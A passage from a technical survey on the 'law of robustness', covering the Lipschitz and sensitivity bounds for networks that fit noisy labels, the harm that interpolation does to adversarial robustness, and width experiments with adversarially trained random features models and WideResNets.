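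The lower bound is easiest to see for networks with N < d neurons. Such a network depends on its input only through an N-dimensional projection, which multiplies the distance between two random inputs by about √(N/d). The output must go from +1 to −1 over this shorter distance, so the Lipschitz constant is at least of order √(d/N). This argument proves the conjecture when n is proportional to d, but its bound does not grow with n.

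Bubeck and colleagues also trained both layers of ReLU networks on 10,000 random examples, with d between 10 and 5,000. When N = n, the largest gradient at 1,000 random inputs stayed roughly constant as d increased. When N = 10n/d, it grew in proportion to √d. Both results fit the conjecture, although checking gradients only at random inputs can miss steep places next to the training points.

### Why a smooth function cannot fit noise cheaply

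Bubeck and Sellke later proved a much more general bound. They showed that a model with p trained parameters can fit noisy labels only if its Lipschitz constant is at least of order √(nd/p), up to a logarithm. A two-layer network with both layers trained has about Nd parameters, so the bound is again of order √(n/N).

Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, list the assumptions. The labels must contain noise, the model's output must depend smoothly on its parameters, and no parameter may be larger than a fixed power of n and d. The inputs must also satisfy isoperimetry, which means that for every bounded function f with Lipschitz constant L,

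P(|f(x) − E f(x)| ≥ t) ≤ 2·exp(−dt²/(2cL²)).

Inputs drawn uniformly from the unit sphere have this property, as do Gaussian inputs scaled to a length of about one. On such data, a function's output typically differs from its average by only about L/√d, which is 0.1 when d = 100 and L = 1.

The proof combines this concentration with a count of the available functions. Let zᵢ be the noise in label yᵢ, the part that no function of the input can predict. If the training error of a model f is lower than the noise variance by η, its outputs on the training inputs must correlate with the noise, with the average of zᵢf(xᵢ) at least about η/4.

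A function fixed before the data are drawn could have such a correlation only by chance. Its outputs vary by only about L/√d, so the probability of a large enough correlation is at most about exp(−c′nη²d/L²), for some constant c′.

Training, however, chooses the function using the data, so it must be unlikely that any candidate fits the noise. If the p parameters are bounded, a fine grid over their values contains about exp(p·log(…)) functions, and every function in the class is close to one of them. Summing the probabilities over the grid shows that some candidate can fit the noise only if p times the logarithm is at least of order nη²d/L². Solving for L gives L ≥ η√(nd/p), up to constants and the logarithm.

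The grid only has to cover the trained parameters. In a random features model the first layer is fixed independently of the data, so p = N and the bound is √(nd/N). This is √d times the bound for a network of the same width with both layers trained.

### Networks with arbitrarily large weights

The original conjecture puts no limit on the size of the weights, but no finite grid can cover an unbounded set of parameters. This is a real difficulty for deeper networks, because Bubeck and Sellke constructed three-layer networks with very large weights that fit noise far more smoothly than their bound would allow.

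In July 2026, Shmalo (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Two-Layer Neural Networks with Arbitrary Weights*, proved that two-layer networks have no such escape if their activation is ReLU or any other continuous piecewise-linear function. With high probability, every such network that fits the labels has

Lipschitz constant ≥ c√(n/(N·log(CNnd))).

A ReLU neuron is linear on either side of a hyperplane, and its gradient jumps where an input crosses that hyperplane. The proof uses this jump. Two neurons with very large weights can cancel if they share a hyperplane, so Shmalo first merges all neurons that do. Each hyperplane then contains points that lie on no other. Every other neuron is linear near such a point, so the other neurons cannot offset the jump. A function with Lipschitz constant L has a gradient of length at most L on both sides, so the jump is at most 2L.

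Each merged neuron's coefficient is therefore at most about 2L, however large the original weights were. A finite grid can then cover the merged coefficients, so the concentration argument works. On the sphere, the lemma needs at least three dimensions, because in two dimensions a line meets the circle at isolated points, and kinks can nearly cancel.

The lemma also applies to random ReLU features. Their N kinks lie on distinct hyperplanes, so a small Lipschitz constant limits the size of every output weight. The bound √(nd/N) therefore holds without a separate assumption about large weights.

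A smooth activation σ has no kinks, so the two-neuron combination (σ(w·x + h) − σ(w·x))/h can stay smooth as h shrinks to zero, even though its output weights grow like 1/h. Shmalo proved the conjecture for every Lipschitz activation when N = 1, but for smooth activations it remains open at most larger widths. It is also unknown whether the logarithm is necessary. At N = 2n, Shmalo gives an explicit ReLU network that fits any labels between −1 and 1 with a Lipschitz constant below 5, so the bound is tight up to the logarithm at that width.

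### A version for classifiers

The Lipschitz constant is a poor measure of a classifier's sensitivity, since rescaling the score changes its steepness but none of the predictions. In *The Price of Robustness*, von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) instead use class stability, the average distance from an input to the decision boundary. They take a finite set of classifiers and let p be the logarithm of its size, which is roughly the number of parameters if each parameter has limited precision.

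Von Berg and colleagues proved that in high dimensions, for p at least n, a classifier's stability is at most of order √(p/(nd)) if its training error is lower, by a fixed margin, than the best error any classifier in the set achieves on new data. With p close to n, inputs are on average within about 1/√d of the boundary. For this average distance not to shrink as d grows, p must be of order nd. In their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, a dataset of small color photographs, stability increased with network width and followed test accuracy.

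The proof uses the signed distance to the boundary, which is positive on one side and negative on the other. This distance is 1-Lipschitz, so under isoperimetry it varies by only about 1/√d from one input to the next. If the average distance is much larger than 1/√d, almost all inputs lie on the same side of the boundary. A very stable classifier on Gaussian inputs therefore gives nearly every input the same label and can fit exceptions only in small regions around them.

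### The bounds at d = 100, n = 300 and N = 900

The bounds so far are for inputs of length about one, but the inputs in Hassani and Javanmard's regression model have length about √d. Stretching the inputs by a factor of √d divides every gradient by √d. The table gives the bounds under both conventions for a network with d = 100, n = 300 and N = 900, leaving out constants and logarithms.

| Network | Trained parameters p | Bound for inputs of length 1 | Bound for inputs of length 10 |
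|---|---|---|---|
| Random features | N = 900 | √(nd/N) ≈ 5.8 | 0.58 |
| Both layers trained | Nd = 90,000 | √(n/N) ≈ 0.58 | 0.058 |

At this size, the bound is uninformative for the network with both layers trained. Two random inputs of length one are about √2 apart, so any function that outputs +1 at one and −1 at the other already has a Lipschitz constant of at least 1.4. The bound falls to 1 at 300 neurons when both layers are trained, but only at N = nd = 30,000 neurons in the random features model.

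These figures show how the bounds scale and are not guaranteed minimums. For example, the logarithm in Shmalo's theorem is about 17 at this size (taking C = 1), which reduces the bound by a factor of about four, even before any constants are included.

The bound of 5.8 for random features is also lower than the steepness of the target. The target function β·x has a gradient of length 1 when inputs have length 10, which is equivalent to a gradient of length 10 when inputs have length 1. A model that has learned the target is therefore already steep enough to satisfy the law.

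### What ordinary training does with random features

The law limits how smooth an interpolating network can be, but training may return a much steeper one. *Fundamental tradeoffs between memorization and robustness* (Dohmatob, 2021) studies this for random features models and for neural tangent kernel models, whose Nd trained parameters are small changes to the first-layer weights. It uses unit-length inputs and measures sensitivity rather than the Lipschitz constant, because a large Lipschitz constant may come from a tiny region that no test input reaches.

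He found that when N is proportional to d, every random features model with a training error well below the noise variance has a sensitivity of at least order √n, up to logarithmic factors. For the tangent kernel model, the lower bound is √(n/N).

Both bounds follow from the same argument. Write the model as f(x) = θ·Φ(x), where Φ(x) is its feature vector.

- The correlation between the model's outputs and the noise is at most about ‖θ‖ times the typical length of Φ(x), divided by √n. Fitting the noise therefore requires ‖θ‖ to grow like √n.
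- If the features vary in every direction, a long θ gives the output a large variance.
- On the unit sphere, the variance of any function is at most its squared sensitivity divided by d − 1 (the Poincaré inequality). A large variance therefore requires a large sensitivity.

For N random features, these steps give √(nd/N), the same as Bubeck and Sellke's bound with p = N. This bound equals √n up to a constant only because Dohmatob takes N proportional to d.

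He also proved that the minimum-norm interpolator has a sensitivity of this order, except at N = n, where the sensitivity diverges. Sensitivity therefore has a double descent peak. In his simulations, sensitivity and test error had the same pattern of peaks, and a ridge penalty lowered both.

In an infinitely wide network, the features vary very little in some directions, so the second step fails. Dohmatob therefore considers only functions of the form Σᵢ cᵢK(xᵢ, x), where K is the network's kernel, the inner product of two feature vectors. These include the minimum-norm interpolator and every ridge regression solution. If n < d and the kernel has a linear term in x·x′, any such function that fits the noise again has sensitivity at least of order √n. The ReLU kernel has this linear term, unlike the kernel of the absolute value.

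### Why more neurons stop helping

*Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness* (Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli, 2023) studies the minimum-norm interpolator at finite widths much larger than n and d. As the width grows in that range, Bubeck and Sellke's bound eventually becomes too low to be informative. The paper's inputs have length √d, but its sensitivity measure multiplies the gradient's length by the input's length, so the measure does not depend on how the inputs are scaled.

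For random features, they proved that this measure is at least of order n^(1/6), however many neurons the network has. They concluded that the model is not robust at any degree of overparameterization. The proof assumes a smooth activation with a nonzero average slope, and n well below d^(3/2).

The minimum-norm solution is linear in the labels, so its gradient at a test input is a matrix times the label vector. Multiplied by this matrix, independent label noise adds at least a fixed fraction of the matrix's overall size to the gradient. To estimate that size, Bombari and colleagues separate the inverse of the kernel matrix from what they call the interaction matrix, which measures how the features' gradients at the test input line up with the features of the training inputs. When n is at least of order d, their estimates give a bound of order d/√n, which the condition on n ensures is larger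 than n^(1/6). At d = 100 and n = 300, d/√n is about 5.8, the same as the general bound at N = 900. The general bound is smaller for larger N, while d/√n does not depend on N.

If the kernel has a linear term, each training example adds a multiple of its input xᵢ to the gradient, and this contribution is the same at every test input. Label noise therefore affects the gradient much as it affects the coefficients of a linear regression. For inputs of length √d and n above d, the noise adds a vector of length about τ√(d/n), where τ is its standard deviation. Adding neurons approximates the infinite-width kernel better but doesn't remove its linear term.

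An even activation (σ(−t) = σ(t)) has no linear part. Each training example's contribution is then proportional to xᵢ·z, where z is the test input, and is smaller by a factor of about √d than it would be with a linear part. In simulations at d = 1,000, Bombari and colleagues found that as the network widened, the sensitivity of random features leveled off with a tanh activation but kept falling with t².

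For the tangent kernel model with an even activation, they proved that the measure is at most of order √(n/N), up to a logarithmic factor, when N is between order n and order d. To get this bound, they multiplied the length of the label vector, about √n, by bounds on the inverse kernel matrix and the interaction matrix. The inverse shrinks like 1/(Nd), so a wider network can fit the same labels with a smaller gradient.

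Bombari and colleagues regard this as a proof of the second 2020 conjecture, though for a slightly different measure of robustness. The result covers only the upper end of the conjectured range. When N is well below n, their bound becomes n/N, which is no better than the rate of the original construction. Shmalo lists the question as open for widths well below n.

The contrast between random features and tangent kernels also depends heavily on the activation. With tanh, the tangent kernel model's sensitivity also leveled off, but at about ten times its value with z². An even activation such as z² removes the linear term from both kernels, and Bombari and colleagues conjecture that this symmetry may be essential for robustness.

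With an even activation, both models give the same output for x and −x, so neither can learn any part of a linear target, a limitation that sensitivity does not measure. On Hassani and Javanmard's data, the standard error of both models would be at least 1 + τ², no better than that of a model that always predicts zero.

Bombari and colleagues call a model robust only if the length of the input times the length of the gradient stays bounded as d grows, because they consider attacks whose length is a fixed fraction of the input's length. This product is √d for the true function β·x, so even a perfect model is not robust by this definition. Hassani and Javanmard consider weaker attacks, whose length stays fixed as d grows, and a gradient of length 1 can be acceptable against those.

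### Sensitivity without label noise

A network can be steep even without noise. In the infinite-data setting of Dohmatob and Bietti, the target is a noiseless quadratic function xᵀBx, shifted to have mean zero. They report sensitivity relative to the target's sensitivity and test error relative to its variance, so the scaling of the inputs does not matter.

The fully trained network has quadratic neurons, and stochastic gradient descent finds the best approximation to B that N neurons can represent. That approximation keeps the N largest eigenvalues of B and drops the rest. If the kept eigenvalues account for a share r of the sum of squared eigenvalues, the network's squared sensitivity is r times the target's, and its test error is 1 − r times the target's variance. For example, if all d eigenvalues are equal and N = d/2, both ratios are one half. Sensitivity rises with width until N = d,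 where the network has learned the target completely, and stays constant after that.

In this setting, a wider network is more sensitive because it captures more of a target that is itself steep. The law of robustness does not apply, since there is no noise to fit.

Dohmatob and Bietti found another source of sensitivity in networks whose weights stay close to their random starting values. The trained network's output still includes the function it computed before training, and if the initial weights are too large, the slopes of that function make the trained network less robust. Bombari and colleagues avoid this by pairing each neuron with a copy of opposite sign, so the network outputs zero before training.

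### How necessary width can still be harmful

The law of robustness shows that a network needs many parameters to interpolate noisy labels smoothly, but having enough parameters does not guarantee that the network will be smooth after training. Wide ReLU random features models trained in the ordinary way are not smooth.

Adversarial training finds smooth interpolators because it penalizes sensitivity directly. In very wide models, the trained weights approach the memorizing weights, which cancel the linear part of every ReLU, z/2, and leave only |z|/2, an even function. Adversarial training therefore has nearly the same effect as replacing the ReLU with an even activation, and sensitivity likewise keeps falling with width.

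Adding neurons also smooths the network at the rate the law allows. With inputs of length √d and τ² = 0.5, the shortest memorizing weights have a sensitivity of about 2√(n/N) when N is very large, and the law's bound is √(n/N), ignoring constants. At d = 100, n = 300 and N = 900, the sensitivity is about 1.6 and the bound is 0.58.

On Gaussian inputs, however, an interpolator that smooth cannot predict accurately. If a function's Lipschitz constant stays bounded as d grows, its value on inputs of length one varies by only about 1/√d from one fresh input to the next. It can still match the training labels by rising or falling near each training point, as the network of separate caps does. But the target β·x varies by about 1, so the function misses almost all of that variation on fresh inputs, and its robust error is at least about 1 + τ². As N/n grows, the added neurons make the interpolator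 smoother but less accurate, and Hassani and Javanmard's curves approach this value.

The law also applies only to models whose training error is below the noise level. The true coefficients β have a training error of about τ² and, for inputs of length √d, a sensitivity of 1. A linear model can represent them with d parameters, far fewer than the nd that a smooth interpolator needs. Adversarial training need not fit all the noise either, and under a strong enough attack it returns the zero model, which has zero sensitivity. The extra width is therefore unnecessary if a training error of τ² is acceptable. Models that fit the noise also face separate limits on their robust error.

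The conflict between smoothness and accuracy depends on the inputs forming a single cluster. Bubeck and Sellke's theorem also covers mixtures of isoperimetric distributions, such as several well-separated clusters. A smooth function must be nearly constant within each cluster but can take different values on different clusters. If the correct answer depends mainly on the cluster, a network with about nd parameters could predict it accurately on new inputs and still fit a few noisy labels at isolated points. The width required for smooth interpolation therefore does not necessarily make predictions worse on such data.

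## Whether the harm comes from width or from fitting noise

Robust error could rise with width because extra neurons are harmful in themselves, or only because they let training fit the noise in the labels. The remedy in the first case is a smaller model, but in the second a large model is safe as long as training stops short of an exact fit.

Most of the theory on this question concerns linear regression, where researchers cannot vary width alone but can vary the noise and how closely the model fits the data.

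### How fitting noise makes an accurate model fragile

Hao and Zhang (2024), in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, studied the minimum-norm interpolator in linear regression with many more parameters than examples. Their inputs vary much more in some directions than in others, which makes benign overfitting possible. The model fits noisy labels exactly, yet its standard error, measured against the noiseless target, goes to zero as the number of examples n grows. They proved that, unless the noise is very small, its robust error goes to infinity for every positive budget ε, even though the true coefficients have bounded length.

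The reason is easiest to see with a few strong input directions and a great many weak ones, whose variances add up to T. The weak part of a training input has a squared length of about T and is nearly orthogonal to the weak parts of the other inputs. To fit the noise ξᵢ in one label, the interpolator adds ξᵢ/T times the weak part of xᵢ to its coefficients, which contributes ξᵢ²/T to their squared length. Over n examples, this comes to

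‖θ‖² ≈ nτ²/T,

plus the part that represents the signal. A fresh input is nearly orthogonal to all these additions, so they hardly change its prediction. An adversary, however, can move the input directly along them. The robust error is at least S + ε²‖θ‖², with S the standard error, and at most twice that. Benign overfitting requires T/n to go to zero, so nτ²/T diverges.

Suppose n = 1,000 and τ² = 0.5. The signal has coefficient 1 on one direction with variance 1, and a million weak directions have variance 0.00001 each, so T = 10. The interpolator's standard error is about 0.001, but its squared sensitivity is about 51, compared with 1 for the true coefficients. An attack with ε = 0.1, about 3 percent of an input's length, adds at least 0.5 to its squared error.

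In this example, a ridge penalty of λ = 0.1 greatly reduces the squared sensitivity, to about 1.2, while the standard error rises to about 0.01, which is ten times the interpolator's but still small. Hao and Zhang proved that a similar tradeoff occurs whenever the variances and the true coefficients both decay slowly enough across directions. Any ridge penalty that keeps the robust error bounded then makes the standard error larger than the interpolator's by a factor that grows without limit. The standard error may still go to zero, but more slowly.

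Without noise, the interpolator is the projection of the true coefficients onto the span of the training inputs, so it is never more sensitive than the target. Hao and Zhang conclude that fitting noise causes the fragility. They also prove a version for a two-layer neural tangent kernel model with N much larger than d². Their lower bound on that model's robust error depends on n, τ², ε and the variances of the inputs, but not on N.

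### Exact fitting can hurt without noise

A projection of the true coefficients can still be a poor choice under attack. Donhauser and colleagues studied linear regression with isotropic Gaussian inputs and noiseless labels y = β·x. They compared the minimum-norm interpolator with ridge regression under consistent attacks, which cannot change the true answer. Let e be the amount by which the fitted coefficient along β falls short of 1, and let h be the length of the fitted weights orthogonal to β. Then

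robust error = e² + (1 + ε²)h² + ε√(8/π) · h√(e² + h²).

The standard error, e² + h², weights the two mistakes equally, but a consistent attack acts only on h. A ridge penalty increases e and reduces h, so it can lower the robust error even when it raises the standard error.

When d exceeds n, the interpolator has e = 1 − n/d and h² = (n/d)(1 − n/d). At d/n = 4 and ε = 0.4, its robust error is 1.02, slightly worse than the 1.00 of a model that always predicts zero. The best ridge penalty lowers the robust error to about 0.96 but raises the standard error from 0.75 to 0.82. The labels in this example have no noise, and the orthogonal weight appears because n inputs cannot determine d coefficients.

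This does not contradict Hao and Zhang, who study when the robust error blows up. The blow-up requires noise, but an interpolator can do worse than a regularized model even without noise.

Donhauser and colleagues found the same effect in adversarially trained logistic regression with noiseless labels. Their attacks change every coordinate by up to ε, and the true label depends on a single coordinate. At d/n = 8, the classifier's standard and robust error both rose when they kept reducing the ridge penalty after it already got every attacked training example right. The overfitting remained when they trained with consistent attacks, which never push an input across the true boundary. Noise from the attacks therefore doesn't fully explain it, although at ε = 0.1 the original attacks can push about 8 percent of the inputs across.

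They conjecture that a classifier with the largest possible margin on every training example has to spread its weight over many coordinates, which this type of attack exploits. Flipping some training labels lowered the robust error of the unpenalized classifier because it made a perfect fit impossible. A well-chosen penalty still gave better results than flipping labels.

### More features and a relatively stronger attack

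Fitting noisy labels exactly can also become less harmful as a model grows. Ribeiro and Schön (2022), in *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks*, studied the minimum-norm interpolator with isotropic inputs and noisy labels. For ‖β‖ = 1 and d > n, its squared sensitivity is about

‖θ‖² ≈ n/d + τ²n/(d − n),

and both terms fall as d grows. The outcome changes if one rescales the inputs to keep their length fixed, or if the adversary may change every coordinate by up to ε. In the second case, what matters is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, which Ribeiro and Schön found in simulations to be about 0.8√d times their Euclidean length. When d is much larger than n, the factor that multiplies ε² in the robust error is then roughly as follows.

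| Scaling of the inputs | Euclidean attack | Attack on every coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Each coordinate has variance 1 | (1 + τ²)n/d, falls with d | 0.64(1 + τ²)n, constant |
| The input's length stays fixed | (1 + τ²)n, constant | 0.64(1 + τ²)nd, grows with d |

The harm in the lower right cell can occur without fitting noise or any training. In another of their examples, each feature equals y/√d plus independent noise of variance 1/d, and the best predictor gives every feature a coefficient of 1/√d. Its standard error is 1/d, but an attack that changes every feature by ε shifts its prediction by ε√d. With 10,000 features and ε = 0.01, the standard error is 0.0001 and the shift is 1, which is one standard deviation of the label.

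In this example, extra features are harmful in themselves, but only because the attack grows relative to the inputs. A typical feature has a size of about 0.014, so a change of 0.01 is not small. Ribeiro and Schön describe this as a mismatch between the attack and the scaling. Adding neurons to a random features model changes neither the inputs nor the attack budget, so this mismatch cannot explain why the model's robust error rises with width.

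### A cost that no interpolator can avoid

All these results concern particular interpolators, and a better one might avoid the damage. Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, considered every possible interpolator. Their inputs fill the unit cube in a fixed dimension d, with a density bounded above and below. The target is an unknown smooth function. They derived the minimax robust error, the robust error of the best estimator on its least favorable target. The estimator may use any algorithm or architecture, but its error on every training label must be at most δ, so it interpolates exactly when δ = 0.

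For targets with a bounded Lipschitz constant, the minimax robust error is, up to constant factors,

ε² + n^(−2/(d+2)) + ∫ E[ max over i with ‖xᵢ − x‖ ≤ ε of (|ξᵢ| − δ)₊² ] dx.

The subscript + replaces negative values by zero, and the maximum is zero if no training input lies within ε of x. The first term reflects how much the target can change within the attack ball, and the second is the usual error from learning from n examples. Together they give the best rate when interpolation is not required. The integral is the extra error from interpolating. It disappears at ε = 0, so interpolation need not harm the standard error.

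The lower bound has a short proof. Suppose the target is zero everywhere, so every label is pure noise. An estimator that fits each label to within δ has magnitude at least |ξᵢ| − δ at xᵢ. The adversary moves the test input to whichever training input in the ball has the largest noise. To show that an interpolator can achieve this rate, Peng and Yang take an optimal ordinary estimator and change its values only at the training inputs, or in tiny neighborhoods around them if the function needs to be continuous.

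Counting the noisy points within reach of an attack shows how large the harm can be. If inputs are spread uniformly over a unit square and ε = 0.056, the attack disc covers 1 percent of the square. With Gaussian noise, and ignoring the edges of the square, the integral has the following values.

| n | Average number of training points in the disc | Cost at δ = 0 | Cost at δ = 2τ |
|---|---|---|---|
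| 100 | 1 | 0.85τ² | 0.01τ² |
| 1,000 | 10 | 3.7τ² | 0.11τ² |
| 10,000 | 100 | 7.7τ² | 0.72τ² |

More data hurts an interpolator because it puts more noisy points within the adversary's reach, and the largest of many noise values is larger than the largest of a few. Peng and Yang call this the curse of sample size. More data instead reduces the error of an estimator that averages over neighboring points.

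The cost depends on δ as follows:

- If δ is at least a large enough multiple of √(log n), interpolation does not change the rate.
- If δ grows more slowly than √(log n), by a fixed power of log n, and balls of radius ε typically contain at least one training point, the robust error cannot shrink as fast as any power of 1/n.
- If δ is at most a constant multiple of τ, the robust error does not go to zero once nε^d is of order 1. When nε^d exceeds a large multiple of log n, the error grows like log(nε^d), and the estimator eventually does worse than one that always predicts zero.

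The threshold √(log n) is also the order of the largest noise value in the training set, which is about 4τ for n = 10,000. A good estimator that does not interpolate already fits its labels that closely, so the harmless range of δ includes little that would ordinarily count as interpolation.

In simulations with one input coordinate between −2 and 2 and noise of variance 0.5, Peng and Yang compared local polynomial regression with an interpolating version of it. For one target, at ε = 0.1, raising the number of training points n from 80 to 300 lowered the median robust error of local polynomial regression from 0.19 to 0.12 but raised the interpolator's from 1.23 to 2.25. An interval extending ε on either side of an input contains 4 training points on average at n = 80 and 15 at n = 300. The calculation behind the table gives added errors from interpolation of about 1.2 and 2.2, which account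 for nearly all of the interpolator's error.

They also trained a network with three hidden layers on 300 examples to predict cars' fuel economy from their weight and horsepower. Between epochs 30 and 1,000, the median standard error rose from 0.60 to 0.68, while the robust error at ε = 0.1 rose from 1.31 to 3.04. The network's size stayed the same, so the increase must come from longer training and the closer fit it produced.

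### When the training points are out of reach

This harm arises only if the adversary can move a test input to a training input. In Hassani and Javanmard's model with d = 100, a test input is typically about 14 units from each training input, and the adversary can move it by at most 2. The integral is then practically zero, so Peng and Yang's mechanism cannot explain the random features curves. Peng and Yang also observe that a higher dimension spreads the data out and makes interpolation less damaging.

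Fitting noisy labels can be nearly harmless. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification* (Chen, Cao and Gu, 2021) proves that, under moderate perturbations, adversarially trained linear classifiers on a mixture of sub-Gaussian clusters can overfit noisy training data and still come close to the lowest possible standard and robust errors. Hao and Zhang consider this consistent with their own theorem, because the result applies when the noise level is low.

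Noise-fitting does always separate robust training error from robust test error if the model is smooth enough. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, proved this in trying to connect the law of robustness to generalization under attack. If a model has Lipschitz constant L and mean squared training error R, an attack can raise its training error to at most (√R + Lε)². Its robust test error is at least the noise variance τ², since no model can predict the noise. Therefore

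robust test error − robust training error ≥ τ² − (√R + Lε)².

For an exact fit with τ² = 0.5 and Lε = 0.3, the gap is at least 0.41. More and colleagues then give an upper bound on the gap for functions with a given Lipschitz constant. Together, the two bounds show that a model fitting below the noise level must have a large Lipschitz constant. For small ε, the constant must be at least of order n^(1/d), a bound that does not depend on the number of parameters.

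The bound is weak in the proportional limit, since n^(1/d) is only 1.06 at n = 300 and d = 100. A large gap also doesn't imply harm, because a model's robust test error can be close to the best possible while its training error is much lower.

### What the random features curves add

In Hassani and Javanmard's curves, which vary only width, robust error rises as width grows even when the labels are noiseless, so label noise is not necessary for the harm.

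The harm does not require an exact fit either. At n/d = 3, τ² = 0.5 and ε = 1, chance correlations in the sample start to raise robust error at N/n ≈ 0.5, where the network has too few neurons to fit all the labels.

Adversarial training can interpolate when the model is wide, so interpolation can't be ruled out as an explanation for part of the curves. Peng and Yang distinguish the random features results from their own on the grounds that the adversarially trained model does not interpolate, but this is not true of wide models. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) proves that with more parameters than examples, adversarial training returns the minimum-norm interpolator whenever ε is positive but below a threshold that depends on the data. The proof works for any norm in the attack term, and the sensitivity s(θ) is a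 norm of the output weights, so the proof also applies to the random features loss. At n = 300, the threshold for a very wide network is roughly 0.2√(N/n), so once N is about 25 times n, training fits every label exactly even with ε = 1. At a fixed N/n, the threshold falls slowly as n grows, but only because a few extreme labels are the hardest to fit.

Interpolation contributes to the high robust error of very wide models, but an exact fit can be harmless. In the noiseless example with abundant data, ordinary and adversarial training both fit nearly every label, but only the adversarially trained model loses robustness as it widens, because it memorizes the labels instead of recovering β. A suitable ridge penalty removes the damage in the same setting, so width alone is not enough to cause harm.

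The explanation consistent with all these cases is that training fits features of the sample that do not carry over to new inputs. These features include label noise, but also chance correlations and the signal itself when the network memorizes it one example at a time. Width matters because a wider network can memorize labels with less sensitivity to input changes, so adversarial training relies more on memorizing as neurons are added.

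## Width and robustness when the first layer is trained

A random neuron's weight vector lies almost entirely in directions that do not affect the target. When d = 100, only about 1 percent of its squared length lies along β. With a frozen first layer, training can only adjust the output weights so that the neurons' responses to the irrelevant directions cancel. The linear parts of these responses can cancel exactly, but in a wide model that recovers β, the nonlinear parts still add about d/N to the squared sensitivity.

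A network that trains its first layer can change the directions of its neurons' weight vectors. With output weights 1 and −1, two ReLU neurons pointing along β and −β compute β·x exactly, and their combined output doesn't depend on any direction of x orthogonal to β. If all N neurons point along β or −β, the network can compute only weighted sums of max(β·x, 0) and max(−β·x, 0). It then has two effective parameters at any width, which is too few to memorize the training labels.

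### Learning the directions that matter

*Limitations of Lazy Training of Two-layers Neural Networks* (2019) identifies this lack of adaptation to the target as a key reason why random features perform poorly. Dohmatob and Bietti measured its effect in their infinite-data setting. When a quadratic target depends equally on a tenth of the input directions and the random weights favor no direction, random features capture only 10 percent of the target's variance, however large N/d becomes. The fully trained network captures all of the variance with d/10 neurons, and adding more neurons has no effect.

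That network trains without an adversary. Mousavi-Hosseini, Javanmard and Erdogdu (2024), in *Robust Feature Learning for Multi-Index Models in High Dimensions*, studied robust training when the label depends on the input only through a few projections. They proved that under Euclidean attacks and squared loss, the best robust predictor needs only those projections. This is because averaging any predictor over the irrelevant directions gives one that does at least as well under attack. Restricting the adversary to the relevant directions can only weaken its attack on the original predictor, and even then the original's dependence on the other directions acts like independent noise and adds to its error. The argument requires the irrelevant part of the input to be independent of the relevant part and the label.

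They therefore propose training the first layer in the ordinary way, then training the output weights adversarially on new examples. The first stage needs more data as d grows, but the numbers of neurons and examples required for the second stage do not depend on d. The theorem sets a minimum width but no maximum, and the number of examples it requires does not grow with N, so extra neurons do no harm in this setting.

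Learned features may not fully explain the robustness, because the second stage also limits the norm of the output weights to a constant divided by √N. This bounds the network's Lipschitz constant at every width, and in random features models a suitable ridge penalty also prevents memorization. But learned directions allow a much tighter limit. Neurons that point along ±β can represent β·x with √N‖θ‖ = 2, whereas wide random features need about 2√d, or 20 at d = 100.

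Adversarial training may not find these directions by itself. In simulations with d = N = 100 and ε = 1, Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues found that training all layers adversarially from a random start gave considerably higher robust error than starting with a conventionally trained first layer. Every step used fresh examples, so overfitting to a finite sample cannot explain the difference. Theory for wide networks whose first-layer weights barely change does not settle the question, and *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* lists finite width and feature learning as open problems.

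### Wider image classifiers under adversarial training

The best-known experiments on width use deep image classifiers. In *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained 34-layer WideResNets on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. They multiplied the number of channels in each layer by a widening factor of 1, 5 or 10, and used attacks that could change each color value by up to 8/255 of its range.

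Their main training method, TRADES, minimizes the ordinary loss plus λ times a penalty on how much an attack changes the network's predictions. They also used plain adversarial training, which corresponds to robust empirical risk minimization. They measured three percentages:

- Natural accuracy is the share of unperturbed images that the network classifies correctly.
- Perturbation stability is the share whose predicted class the attack cannot change, whether or not the prediction is right.
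- Robust accuracy is the share that the network classifies correctly even under attack.

| Training | Widening factor | Natural accuracy | Perturbation stability | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, λ = 6 | 1 | 76.3 | 69.3 | 47.8 |
| TRADES, λ = 6 | 5 | 84.4 | 68.3 | 54.5 |
| TRADES, λ = 6 | 10 | 84.9 | 67.3 | 54.2 |
| TRADES, best λ (9) | 1 | 73.8 | 71.9 | 48.0 |
| TRADES, best λ (12) | 5 | 81.6 | 72.0 | 55.6 |
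| TRADES, best λ (18) | 10 | 82.2 | 72.0 | 56.4 |
| Plain adversarial training | 1 | 77.3 | 66.5 | 48.0 |
| Plain adversarial training | 5 | 85.8 | 62.2 | 50.9 |
| Plain adversarial training | 10 | 85.6 | 61.6 | 50.1 |

At λ = 6, natural accuracy rises and stability falls as width increases. Robust accuracy improves greatly between width factors 1 and 5, then falls by 0.3 points at factor 10, a drop within the variation between runs. The drop under plain adversarial training is larger, about 0.75 points, but each figure comes from only three runs.

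Wider networks needed a larger λ. At their best settings, the networks with width factors 5 and 10 had the same stability, but the wider one had higher natural and robust accuracy. Wu and colleagues found the same pattern on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Raising λ from 6 to 18 increased the widest network's robust accuracy from 30.5 to 33.0 percent, while the best result at width factor 5 was 31.6 percent. With the DenseNet architecture, a larger λ helped the wide network by only about 0.3 points.

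One method avoids a new search for λ at every width by adjusting it automatically during training. It keeps the ratio of the ordinary loss to the robustness penalty near the value that worked best in a narrow network. For the widest CIFAR-10 network, it gave λ ≈ 16.4 and a robust accuracy of 56.5 percent. This took 50 GPU hours, compared with 192 for a manual search.

The decline in stability makes wider networks look more vulnerable than they are, because stability also includes wrong answers that an attack cannot change. Subtracting robust accuracy from stability gives the share of these stable mistakes. At λ = 6, this share falls from 21.5 percent at width factor 1 to 13.1 percent at width factor 10, which more than accounts for the loss of stability. The share of correct answers that an attack can overturn barely changes, from 37 to 36 percent. But the wider network is more fragile under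 plain adversarial training, where that share rises from 38 to 41 percent.

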